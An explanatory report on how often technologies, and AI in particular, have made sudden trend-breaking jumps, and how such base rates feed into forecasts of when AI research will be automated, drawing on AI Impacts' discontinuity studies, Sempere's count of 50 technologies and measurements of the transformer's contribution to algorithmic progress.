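# Base Rates of Paradigm-Shifting Breakthroughs and Forecasts of AI Research Automation

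## What is a base rate of breakthroughs, and why do AI forecasters want one?

Leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies use their current systems to help build the next ones, and some intend to automate the whole research process. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on the findings of an expert workshop (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). The date matters because automated research could speed up AI progress, leaving people less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them.

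Most forecasters who try to predict when AI research will be automated extend a trend. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes this as the standard method of AI forecasting. Even if the trend reaches automated research only several years from now, a breakthrough could bring it sooner. To estimate how likely that is, a forecaster can start from how often comparable breakthroughs have happened in the past.

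### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters use it as a starting probability for the next case, and they call the past cases they treat as comparable the reference class.

Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks. Of the last 20 kitchens this builder fitted, 12 ran late, so the base rate of lateness is 60% before anyone looks at the plans. But the house is a hundred years old, and of the five kitchens the builder fitted in houses of that age, four ran late. In this narrower reference class the base rate is 80%, but it rests on only five cases. Both classes are defensible, because the wider one has more cases but those in the narrower one are more like this job. Much of the forecast therefore depends on which class the forecaster chooses.

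Breakthroughs are hard to count because there is no ready-made list of them, and people disagree about what belongs on one. They are also counted over time rather than as outcomes of separate cases, so the denominator is years. Forecasters therefore want a breakthrough rate, the expected number per year.

### What people mean by a paradigm shift

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists usually work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model problems. He described a paradigm shift as what happens when a field accumulates puzzles its paradigm cannot solve, until it adopts a new paradigm with different questions and different standards for what counts as an answer.

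Writers on AI use the phrase more loosely. It can mean a new method that changes how a field works, a jump on a measured trend, or a lasting change in the slope of that trend. An advance can be any one of these without being the others. In an invented example, a measure of machine ability, in hours, doubles every year, and one advance arrives between year 2 and year 3.

| Effect of the advance | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
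|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, same trend | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Jump | 1 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Change of slope | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 108 | 324 |

In the top row, researchers have replaced their old method with a new one. Every textbook changes, but the measure keeps doubling each year, perhaps because the old method was reaching its limits and the new one only sustained the trend. In the middle row, an engineer has found a fault that held back every machine. The field works as it did before, but the measure gains two years of progress at once and then goes back to doubling. In the bottom row, somebody has found a cheaper way to run the same experiments, and the measure now triples each year. The difference is small in year 3, when the reading is 12 instead of 8, but by year 6 the series has overtaken the one in the middle row.

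The jump saves two years no matter how far away the target is, while the steeper slope saves more time on more distant targets. For example, the old trend reaches 4,000 hours in year 12, compared with year 10 for the series with the jump and year 9 for the series with the steeper slope.

A trend-breaking breakthrough is an advance that lifts progress on a stated measure clearly above its earlier trend, through either a sudden jump or a steeper slope. Even a famous new method does not qualify if progress stays on the earlier trend.

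In real data, it is often hard to tell a jump from a change of slope, and the answer can depend on a few points at the end of a chart. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of research inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue for a single step up, at the model called Mythos, with the rate otherwise unchanged. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

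"Paradigm shift" can also mean the automation of AI research itself. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists "paradigmatic shifts in AI production" among the credible reasons why progress might depart from its trend, and gives substantial automation of AI research as its example. Using counts of such shifts to predict automation would be circular.

### When a trend already contains its breakthroughs

A forecaster who extends a trend has already accounted for advances that continue at their usual frequency. Suppose that routine engineering alone would multiply a measure by 1.5 each year, and that every year somebody also finds an improvement that multiplies it by a further 4/3. The measure then doubles every year. A forecaster who extends the doubling and adds something for next year's improvement has counted that improvement twice. Frequent advances therefore don't need a separate term in the forecast,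 and if they stopped, the measure would fall below the trend.

But if advances of a certain size come only once in ten years, a six-year record may well contain none, and extending that record leaves out the possibility of one. A base rate would help forecasters account for such rare advances. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), asks whether he and his colleagues should model new paradigms as a percentage chance per year of changing the slope. They would then need to estimate that percentage, counting only advances that the slope does not already include.

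### Stages of automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. AI can take over part of any of these activities, and authors use "automation" for very different degrees of AI involvement. Toner and colleagues apply the word to everything from any use of AI that speeds up the work to AI systems driving the entire process. Epoch AI splits the work into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. Three stages along this range matter for forecasts.

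In the AI assistance stage, people direct the research and AI does parts of it, sometimes large ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some staff at leading companies now delegate all their coding to AI. METR found that Anthropic's researchers remain in control and that most of the speed-up comes from AI as an assistant. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

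An automated coder is an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of an AI project. Under AI Futures Project's test, a project with no human coders that lets the AI use 5% of its computing power should go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. A researcher who delegates all coding today may still be specifying, checking and repairing the work, so delegation alone does not meet the test. An automated coder may still lack research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results.

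Full automation of AI research means that AI systems advance AI without human help at least as fast as human researchers would. This definition follows *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in late 2025 for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He takes computing power and data as given and allows the systems to consult a person occasionally. AI Futures Project sets a higher bar with its "superhuman AI researcher", whose research taste must equal the top human researcher's. Two forecasts of "automated AI research" may therefore describe different events.

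### The time horizon

Forecasters most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon towards these stages. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then runs an AI on the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates the human time to the AI's chance of success, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

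The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These times measure task difficulty, not how long the model runs, and they do not mean that it can do anything a person can do in five hours. METR's tasks are tidier than most research work, with clear instructions and checkable answers. Greenblatt guessed that the horizon on real engineering tasks inside an AI company was about half of METR's figure.

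Turning the horizon into a date requires two more choices. The first is how fast the horizon will grow. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data from early 2026, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It attributes the increase to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and expects growth to slow once that training takes a sizeable share of computing budgets. The second choice is how long a horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo wonders whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years.

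Going from a time horizon of 16 hours to one of a working year, about 2,000 hours, requires seven doublings. That would take about four years at METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. The choice of doubling time therefore changes the forecast by nearly two years, even without assuming a breakthrough.

### The argument from rarity

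Greenblatt was answering a prediction by Anthropic that "powerful AI", which he took to include full automation of AI research, would arrive by early 2027. His argument has a form that applies to other dates as well:

1. On the present trend, full automation of AI research comes late, that is, after the date in question.
2. Automation by that date therefore needs progress above the trend.
3. Progress that far above the trend needs either a trend-breaking breakthrough or strong feedback from partial automation, with AI assistance speeding up research enough to bend the trend.
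4. Trend-breaking breakthroughs are rare.
5. Early automation is therefore unlikely.

Greenblatt extrapolated the time horizon trend to about 16 hours at 50% success by the end of 2026. He thought Anthropic's prediction required AI to be doing essentially all research engineering by then. He estimated that breakthroughs large enough to close this gap happen closer to once every ten years than once every couple of years, at least for software engineering, and he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%.

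The rarity of breakthroughs does not establish the conclusion on its own, because strong feedback would also produce a large speed-up. Greenblatt addresses feedback separately, estimating that making engineers effectively ten times faster might make AI progress only around 70% faster, since coding is one input among several. He expects a large speed-up only from much more capable systems. He also rejects two other routes, a better way of scaling up reinforcement learning and a time horizon trend that steepens on its own. Anyone who accepts either route has reason to doubt premise 3 as stated.

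The claim that breakthroughs are rare (premise 4) can be checked most directly, using the record of sudden jumps in AI and other technologies. The answer also depends on how we turn a handful of past cases into a probability and whether breakthroughs come faster as more people and machines look for them. Published forecasts combine the trend with the breakthrough rate, and their results so far test both the reading of the trend (premise 1) and the conclusion (premise 5). Premises 1 to 3 address whether automation needs a breakthrough at all, since the trend might reach automation sooner than supposed or feedback might be strong enough without one.

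The list also leaves out an assumption in many forecasts that use a breakthrough rate, which is that a breakthrough would bring full automation. If a breakthrough could raise the trend but still leave some necessary part of research to people, early automation by that route would be less likely than the breakthrough itself.

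## How often have technologies made sudden jumps?

AI is a young field with few past breakthroughs, so forecasters who want a base rate sometimes start from technology in general. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which a technology may have advanced suddenly beyond its trend. It calls such a jump on a measure of progress a discontinuity, and measures its size by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals.

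### How AI Impacts measured a jump

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of possible jumps through Facebook, Quora, personal contacts and a bounty on their website, and they searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. For each case they investigated, they chose a measure and looked for historical data on it. The choice matters because one measure can jump without another. A new cotton gin, for example, might sharply raise the amount of cotton a worker cleans in a day without sharply lowering the cost of cleaning it. The researchers dropped many candidates for lack of usable data and left about fifty unexamined or unfinished.

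They then decided what the trend had been before each data point. They usually treated it as a straight line or an exponential curve, choosing between the two by judgement, and used the average rate of progress over the period they had picked. If progress suddenly sped up, they treated the faster rate as the new trend only after two surprising points in a row. Their records can therefore show a lasting change of slope as one or two jumps.

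AI Impacts measures the size of a jump as the years of progress it represents at the previous rate, minus the years that have actually passed. In its example, a measure that had been rising by two units a year stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Under this method, a field that stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend all at once does not count as having jumped.

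AI Impacts recorded only jumps of at least ten years, and it calls a jump "large" if it equals 100 years or more. The invention in the example falls just short of 100. AI Impacts also calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. When the earlier data are sparse or erratic, a new point off the trend line is not very surprising, however many years the calculation gives.

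### What the investigation found

The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 contained a large one. Twelve trends (32%) had a jump that was both large and robust. Katja Grace (2020), one of the project's main authors, traces these jumps to ten events.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
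|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, a steamship | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
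| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

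AI Impacts calculated a rate of large robust jumps for each trend and found an average of about 0.001 per year, or one in a thousand years. Pooling the years of all the trends gives only about 0.0002 per year, because a few trends include thousands of ancient years with hardly any data. Though rare, these jumps supplied on average 14% of a trend's total progress. Neither of the project's two AI cases, computer chess and the image-recognition system AlexNet, showed a jump of more than ten years.

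Jumps often came with a change in growth rate. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate had changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 ceramic and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who adds a one-off jump to an AI trend and then returns to the old rate will often predict too little progress.

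### Explosives, the telegraph and penicillin

A technology can jump on one measure but not on another. Grace (2015), *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, reports that no explosive in 1940 was twice as effective as TNT, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

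That figure is for energy per weight, and the researchers found no clear improvement in cost. They estimated that an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make, or $111,000 with the cost of the Manhattan Project spread over the first nine bombs. TNT cost about $10,000 a ton (all in 2014 dollars). The comparison is rough, since the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* instead compares nuclear bombs with firebombing raids, and estimates that the nuclear bombs were competitive on cost during the war and about ten times cheaper by 1950. Costs therefore fell quickly, but they may not have fallen in a single step.

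The telegraph cable of 1858 shows how little a huge jump can change in practice. Until then, messages between Europe and North America went by ship and took over a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* finds that for a 140-character message, the cable equaled 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. But Queen Victoria's 98-word message took more than 16 hours to send, and anything longer than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after six weeks, and a lasting replacement took another eight years. The measure was also narrow. Semaphore towers had already sped up messages on land, but they could not cross an ocean, so the transatlantic record does not include that earlier progress.

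Penicillin, by contrast, was an enormous advance that produced no measurable jump. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found no discontinuity of more than ten years in American syphilis cases or deaths. The sharpest fall in deaths, worth about five years of progress, came around 1940, before American doctors had the drug. The previous treatment, a course of arsenic and bismuth, reportedly cured over 90% of the patients who completed it. However, it had serious toxic effects and took about a year, compared with about eight days for penicillin, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to be cured. AI Impacts thinks that any jump was probably in the total burden of treatment, including side effects and time, for which it had no good data, though the older drugs had already been a great improvement on mercury by that measure.

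### Why 32% is an upper bound

AI Impacts mostly studied trends in which somebody already suspected a jump, so its 32% is not an estimate for technology in general. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, a true share of 5%. If tips from the public lead researchers to 38 trends, including 12 of those 50, they will find large jumps in 32% of their sample. The same selection raises the yearly rate, so AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound. It may still have missed some jumps, because its data for several trends cover only a short period.

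The percentage also depends on how the researchers divided up technology. The 1919 flight broke the trend for both passengers and military payloads, and the Great Eastern broke it for two measures of ship size. If we count areas instead of trends, nine of the 21 (43%) had a large robust jump.

### Sempere's count of 50 technologies

In *Added techprior database*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020) looked for sudden jumps in 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, including aviation, candles, condoms and perpetual motion machines. He wanted a sample that had not been selected for jumps. He judged whether each technology had one, and how big it was, mainly from its Wikipedia article. He thought 19 of the technologies had a jump, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the jumps "big", which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

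AI Impacts' standard is stricter. Sempere assumed that about a third of his big jumps would prove large and robust if somebody studied them closely. That would leave four of the 50 technologies, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%.

To get a yearly rate, Sempere measured how long each technology took to make its first big jump. The average was 1,055 years, which implies a rate of about 0.1% a year, close to AI Impacts' figure. Because technologies like printing and aviation have very long early histories in which little happened, he then left printing out and started the clock in 1750, or when the technology began, if later. The remaining 11 waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which implies roughly 1% a year. This rate applies only to technologies that do jump at some point. For a technology we know nothing else about, he multiplied it by the 10% chance of ever having a large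 robust jump and got 0.1% a year.

Sempere then raised both numbers for AI, partly because he thought the language model GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. He gave AI a 30% chance of a large robust jump, at a rate of perhaps 2% a year if it has one. Multiplying these as before gives 0.6% a year. He said he had no principled method for this adjustment and was relying on his experience as a forecaster. He also noted that the figures might apply only while humans do the research.

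AI Impacts has data behind each case, so we can use its sample to see how large jumps get and how they come about, but not to estimate what share of technologies have them. We can estimate that share from Sempere's sample, at least for technologies well known enough to have their own history on Wikipedia. However, he didn't measure the size of the jumps, and each one depends on one person's reading.

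A researcher from the AI Impacts project suggested that Sempere had estimated how many technologies become strong candidates for sudden jumps, while AI Impacts had estimated how many strong candidates are confirmed. Eight of Sempere's technologies overlapped with AI Impacts' cases. He had rated seven of these as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three jumps among the eight, all large and robust. Three out of seven is 43%, somewhat more than the third that Sempere had assumed. He replied that with so few cases, a true rate of 32% would produce three confirmed jumps almost as often as two. Applying 43% to his 12 big jumps would leave about five technologies instead of four, which is still consistent with the estimate of roughly 10%.

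### How much depends on judgement

Sempere suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many of them, and he proposed pooling several people's judgements. He posted his list in response to a long online discussion about AI between Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, objecting that 24% was much higher than the 5% that kept coming up there. One reply provided something like a second opinion by going through his 12 big jumps one at a time.

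The respondent thought that aviation, spaceflight and a method of copying DNA had started from zero, so there was no earlier trend for them to break. AI Impacts excludes such cases too. The rise of petroleum and the speed-up in car production were unsurprising because few people had been trying to improve those measures. The transistor that made integrated circuits possible was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. The respondent counted only printing as a definite case, and rockets and aluminium as probable ones. Nuclear weapons had also started from a new physical effect, but the respondent accepted that they had a huge impact. Including them makes four of the 50, the same number that Sempere reached with his assumption of one third. The match may be a coincidence, because neither measured anything.

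AI Impacts' results are based on data, but they also depend on judgement. Royal Navy tonnage has 11 jumps of more than ten years if we expect linear or exponential growth, but none if we expect a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. The Great Eastern's jump shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13 on the same hyperbola. A strict test can also exclude real jumps. AI Impacts does not count the printing press as a robust discontinuity because its figures for book production are 50 or 100 years apart. Sempere takes this as a sign that the robustness test filters out jumps that lack good data.

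### Which measure, and how broad a field

AI Impacts found 4.6 jumps per trend for product features that people value but that are not the product's whole purpose, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 per trend for all other measures. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people work hardest on the measures they care about most, and so find many small improvements there. If that is right, a broad measure such as the overall speed of AI research should be smoother than a score on one test. A participant in the exchange over Sempere's figures argued, however, that no particular measure has to jump, because a jump in any of the many strategically important abilities would be enough.

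Broad categories raise a similar problem. Robotics contains many technologies, so it has many chances to include a jump, while condoms have few. The AI Impacts researcher therefore thought Sempere's figures might be too high for any specific technology. Sempere checked his data and found big jumps in 24% of both the broader and the narrower categories, although medium ones were more common in the broader group (29% against 10%). In a sample of 50, this is weak evidence. The respondent who had gone through the 12 jumps raised another objection, which is harder to answer. A 24% chance of a jump at some point in a field's history is compatible with a much smaller chance at any particular moment, so forecasts of AI research automation by a given date need the yearly rate.

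Measuring jumps in years also makes them hard to find in fast-moving fields, as a reader of AI Impacts' results pointed out. If a breakthrough raised AI's time horizon overnight from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, it would equal only a little over two years of progress at four months per doubling, and AI Impacts would not record a discontinuity. A jump of ten years at that pace would require 30 doublings and multiply the horizon about a billion times. The jumps that AI Impacts counted are therefore much larger, relative to the trend, than the ones that could bring automated research forward by a few years. Its rate of 0.001 a year is weak evidence about how often those smaller jumps happen.

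### Jumps that money bought

Some of the jumps followed a sudden rise in spending, as with the Manhattan Project, and participants in the exchange recalled several others among AI Impacts' cases. One argued that this made a jump in AI less likely, because investment was unlikely to jump. Leading AI projects cost about $100 million at the time, and they calculated that even a secret $1 trillion project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power. Four years is below AI Impacts' threshold, but it would make a large difference to a forecast of automated research.

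Spending and discovery may also be parts of the same explanation rather than rivals. Most physicists did not think nuclear weapons were plausible until about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1% of a year's national income on them. Grace (2015) suggests that the money may have come because physicists already foresaw a large jump, and because small yearly budgets would have achieved nothing. If she is right, steady spending before a discovery is weak evidence against a jump after it.

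### Does hindsight make everything look continuous?

One critic thought searching historical data for sudden jumps was close to useless, because anyone who looks through enough records can find a measure that rose smoothly. Even the Industrial Revolution and the coronavirus pandemic follow smooth curves on some chart. A few specialists may have watched these measures rise, but the changes were still sudden for everyone who had to react. The critic suggested asking how sudden a development was for the people it affected, such as the Aztecs when European ships arrived.

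Sempere replied that he had not explained jumps away this way. Radar, for example, improved with each of several versions during the Second World War, but he still rated it a big discontinuity because progress was so fast. If he had explained some jumps away, 24% would be too low. AI Impacts also has some protection against this problem, because its researchers compare each point only with earlier data and do not usually search for a better-fitting curve. But they still choose the curve after the event, and the Royal Navy example shows how much the result can depend on that choice.

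Whether research is automated through a sudden jump or through fast but continuous progress makes little difference to forecasts of when it will happen. *Continuity assumptions*, an essay on disagreements about AI safety, points out that a steep but continuous stretch of progress looks like a step from a distance. Six months of extremely fast progress would bring automation forward by almost as much as an overnight jump of the same size. The main difference is that people would have six months of warning.

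### Is AI likely to be an exception?

A base rate for all technologies would be too low for AI if AI were unusually prone to sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers 11 arguments for expecting a jump around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. It finds none of the arguments convincing but treats the question as open.

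AI Impacts answers several arguments for a sudden jump to AGI by arguing that many technologies have had the same feature without jumping. For example, a company that has built one AGI can run a huge number of copies, but all software is easy to copy, and a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. Intelligence might depend on a single simple idea, but people have discovered many simple ideas, and discontinuities have been rare. AI could help improve AI, but positive feedback loops are common and seldom become fast enough to dominate everything else.

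AI Impacts offers another response to the argument that AGI would suddenly become far more valuable on crossing some threshold. It argues that developers who can foresee a large reward will spend more to reach it, until the cost offsets much of the gain. Value for money then rises smoothly even if a technical measure jumps. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, at least when judged by the wartime cost figures.

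The replies that appeal to other technologies depend on the base rate of discontinuities. When AI Impacts called that rate "extremely low", it had verified about five discontinuities of more than ten years. After the larger investigation, Grace wrote that they were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The comparison also assumes that AGI belongs with ordinary technologies. The respondent who had reviewed Sempere's list thought the disagreement was largely about whether general intelligence is a new kind of thing, as nuclear energy was, or an extension of what neural networks already do. Progress could also be fast without a jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* argues that many of the original arguments for a jump also support fast but continuous progress.

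The best reason to think AI could be an exception comes from AI Impacts' own cases. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had had the range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Planes did not gain the necessary range of about 1,600 miles until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the liners. The transatlantic speed record therefore jumped suddenly, even though planes had been getting steadily faster for sixteen years.

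AI might cross a similar threshold in research. A system could work much faster than people but still need them for one step, which would hold the whole process to human speed. AI Impacts objects that people can use an incomplete system as an assistant, which spreads the gains over time. However, it concedes that this does not work for every ability, since a computer that reacts quickly but cannot drive safely cannot make a human driver react faster. If AI research has a step like that, progress could jump when AI learns to do it, even though no single ability had improved suddenly. Such a jump might be foreseeable. Grace notes that anyone who followed the speed of rockets before 1957 could have predicted that the transatlantic record would leap as soon as rockets had the range.

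## How often has AI had a trend-breaking breakthrough?

Large jumps in shipping or explosives are weak evidence about how often smaller ones happen in AI, so AI's own history is better evidence. Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that, at least for the automation of software engineering, trend-breaking breakthroughs come "more like every 10 years than every couple of years". He gave no list of past breakthroughs to support this. To check his estimate, we need a set of candidates and a rule for deciding which ones count.

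### Five candidates since 2010

In 2012 AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. AlexNet was a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical settings. After its win, many researchers switched to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a new design for neural networks that process text. Most language models until then were recurrent networks, such as long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which read a passage one word at a time. A transformer relates all the words in a passage to one another at once, so developers can spread its training over many chips.

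In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, the best-known early product of large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. GPT-3 could attempt tasks it had not been specifically trained for, such as translation, from a few examples in the user's request.

Training on human feedback became common after 2022. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the ones people prefer. OpenAI used the method for InstructGPT in January 2022 and for ChatGPT later that year.

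Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming.

### AlexNet and computer chess

AI Impacts found that AlexNet's improvement did not exceed ten years of progress at the previous rate, whether measured by error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. But a gain worth three or four years would fall below that threshold. The comparison also uses only the previous two years of competition results, which are too few to show clearly whether AlexNet broke a trend.

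The record for computer chess is much longer. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results against one another. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program went from well below the top human players to well above them, again with no jump of more than ten years' progress. So AI can pass human ability in a field without a jump of that size.

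### Was GPT-3 a jump or a bigger budget?

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable settings of a neural network), about ten times as many as the largest earlier language model, which Microsoft had introduced four months before. Sempere suspected a discontinuity because OpenAI had spent more, and built a much larger model, sooner than he expected.

In the exchange over his figures, one participant replied that researchers had already found a scaling law, a regular relation between the resources that go into a model and how well it predicts text. OpenAI bet that the law would continue to hold, and it did. On this view, any jump was in spending, not technology. Someone else objected that the researchers' expectations were irrelevant, and that the test should be how far GPT-3 beat the previous record for predicting text and how long its training took. A participant also suggested that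 steady progress in predicting words could hide a jump in a more important ability, such as writing code, but doubted that GPT-3 had made one.

The best measurements support the spending explanation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate that about 93% of the improvement from an early transformer from 2018 to GPT-3 came from larger models and more data, and about 7% from better algorithms. They also describe how computing power grew much faster around 2018 and 2019, then returned to its earlier growth rate. If spending broke its trend, it probably did so before GPT-3. However, their method assumes that algorithms improve at a steady pace, so it could not have detected a sudden algorithmic improvement in GPT-3.

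### How much did the transformer contribute?

Researchers usually measure an algorithmic advance by how much compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the compute, its gain is 2x. Because successive gains multiply, researchers use logarithms to calculate each one's share of the total, so a 10x gain accounts for half of a 100x total.

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on predicting text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They fitted a formula in which a model's error falls as its number of parameters, N, and its amount of training data, D, increase:

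error = A/N^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are constants they estimated from the results. To represent better algorithms, they let the effective values of N and D grow by a fixed percentage each year, even if the real model and dataset stay the same size. The growth rate that best fits the results is their estimate of algorithmic progress. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, this compounds to a reduction in compute of about 22,000 times.

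They then added a separate term for transformers and estimated the transformer's gain at a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about 20% of the total on the logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of progress. They caution that their method cannot reliably measure single innovations. They also tested whether progress had sped up after any year from 2016 to 2020. The difference was pronounced only when they split the data at the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though their data could not rule out a smaller one.

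In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, and recorded how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer with all the tested improvements reduced it by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Improvements partly overlap, so combining the gains claimed in individual papers overstates progress.

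These small gains could not explain a total gain anywhere near 22,000-fold, so Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. They found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

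| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |

The second row refers to the 2022 Chinchilla scaling rule, under which developers increase the dataset in proportion to the model's size. Even if Ho and colleagues are right about the larger total of 22,000, a gain of 352 would still be 59% of it on a logarithmic scale. But the extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. A small error in how fast the transformer's advantage grows would change the result considerably. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap.

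The transformer may therefore have contributed anywhere from a fifth to nearly three quarters of algorithmic progress in pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is more punctuated than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare design changes. But such a change need not show up as a sudden jump. They estimate that the transformer's gain was about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets, which means that much of the benefit arrived only as budgets grew.

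This also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. If developers train ever larger models of one fixed transformer design, the models seem to become about 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but don't improve at all compared with an ordinary transformer. Some of what looks like steady invention since 2017 may therefore be the transformer's advantage growing as models get larger.

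Improvements also continued for years after AlexNet. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that by 2019, researchers could match its accuracy with 44 times less compute. Greenblatt likewise guesses that the gains from large breakthroughs tend to be spread over time as people work out how best to use them.

### Did better data matter more?

Neither study properly separates better algorithms from better data. Ho and colleagues include gains from better data in their estimate but cannot isolate them. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and left it out of their total. They judged from earlier work that most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

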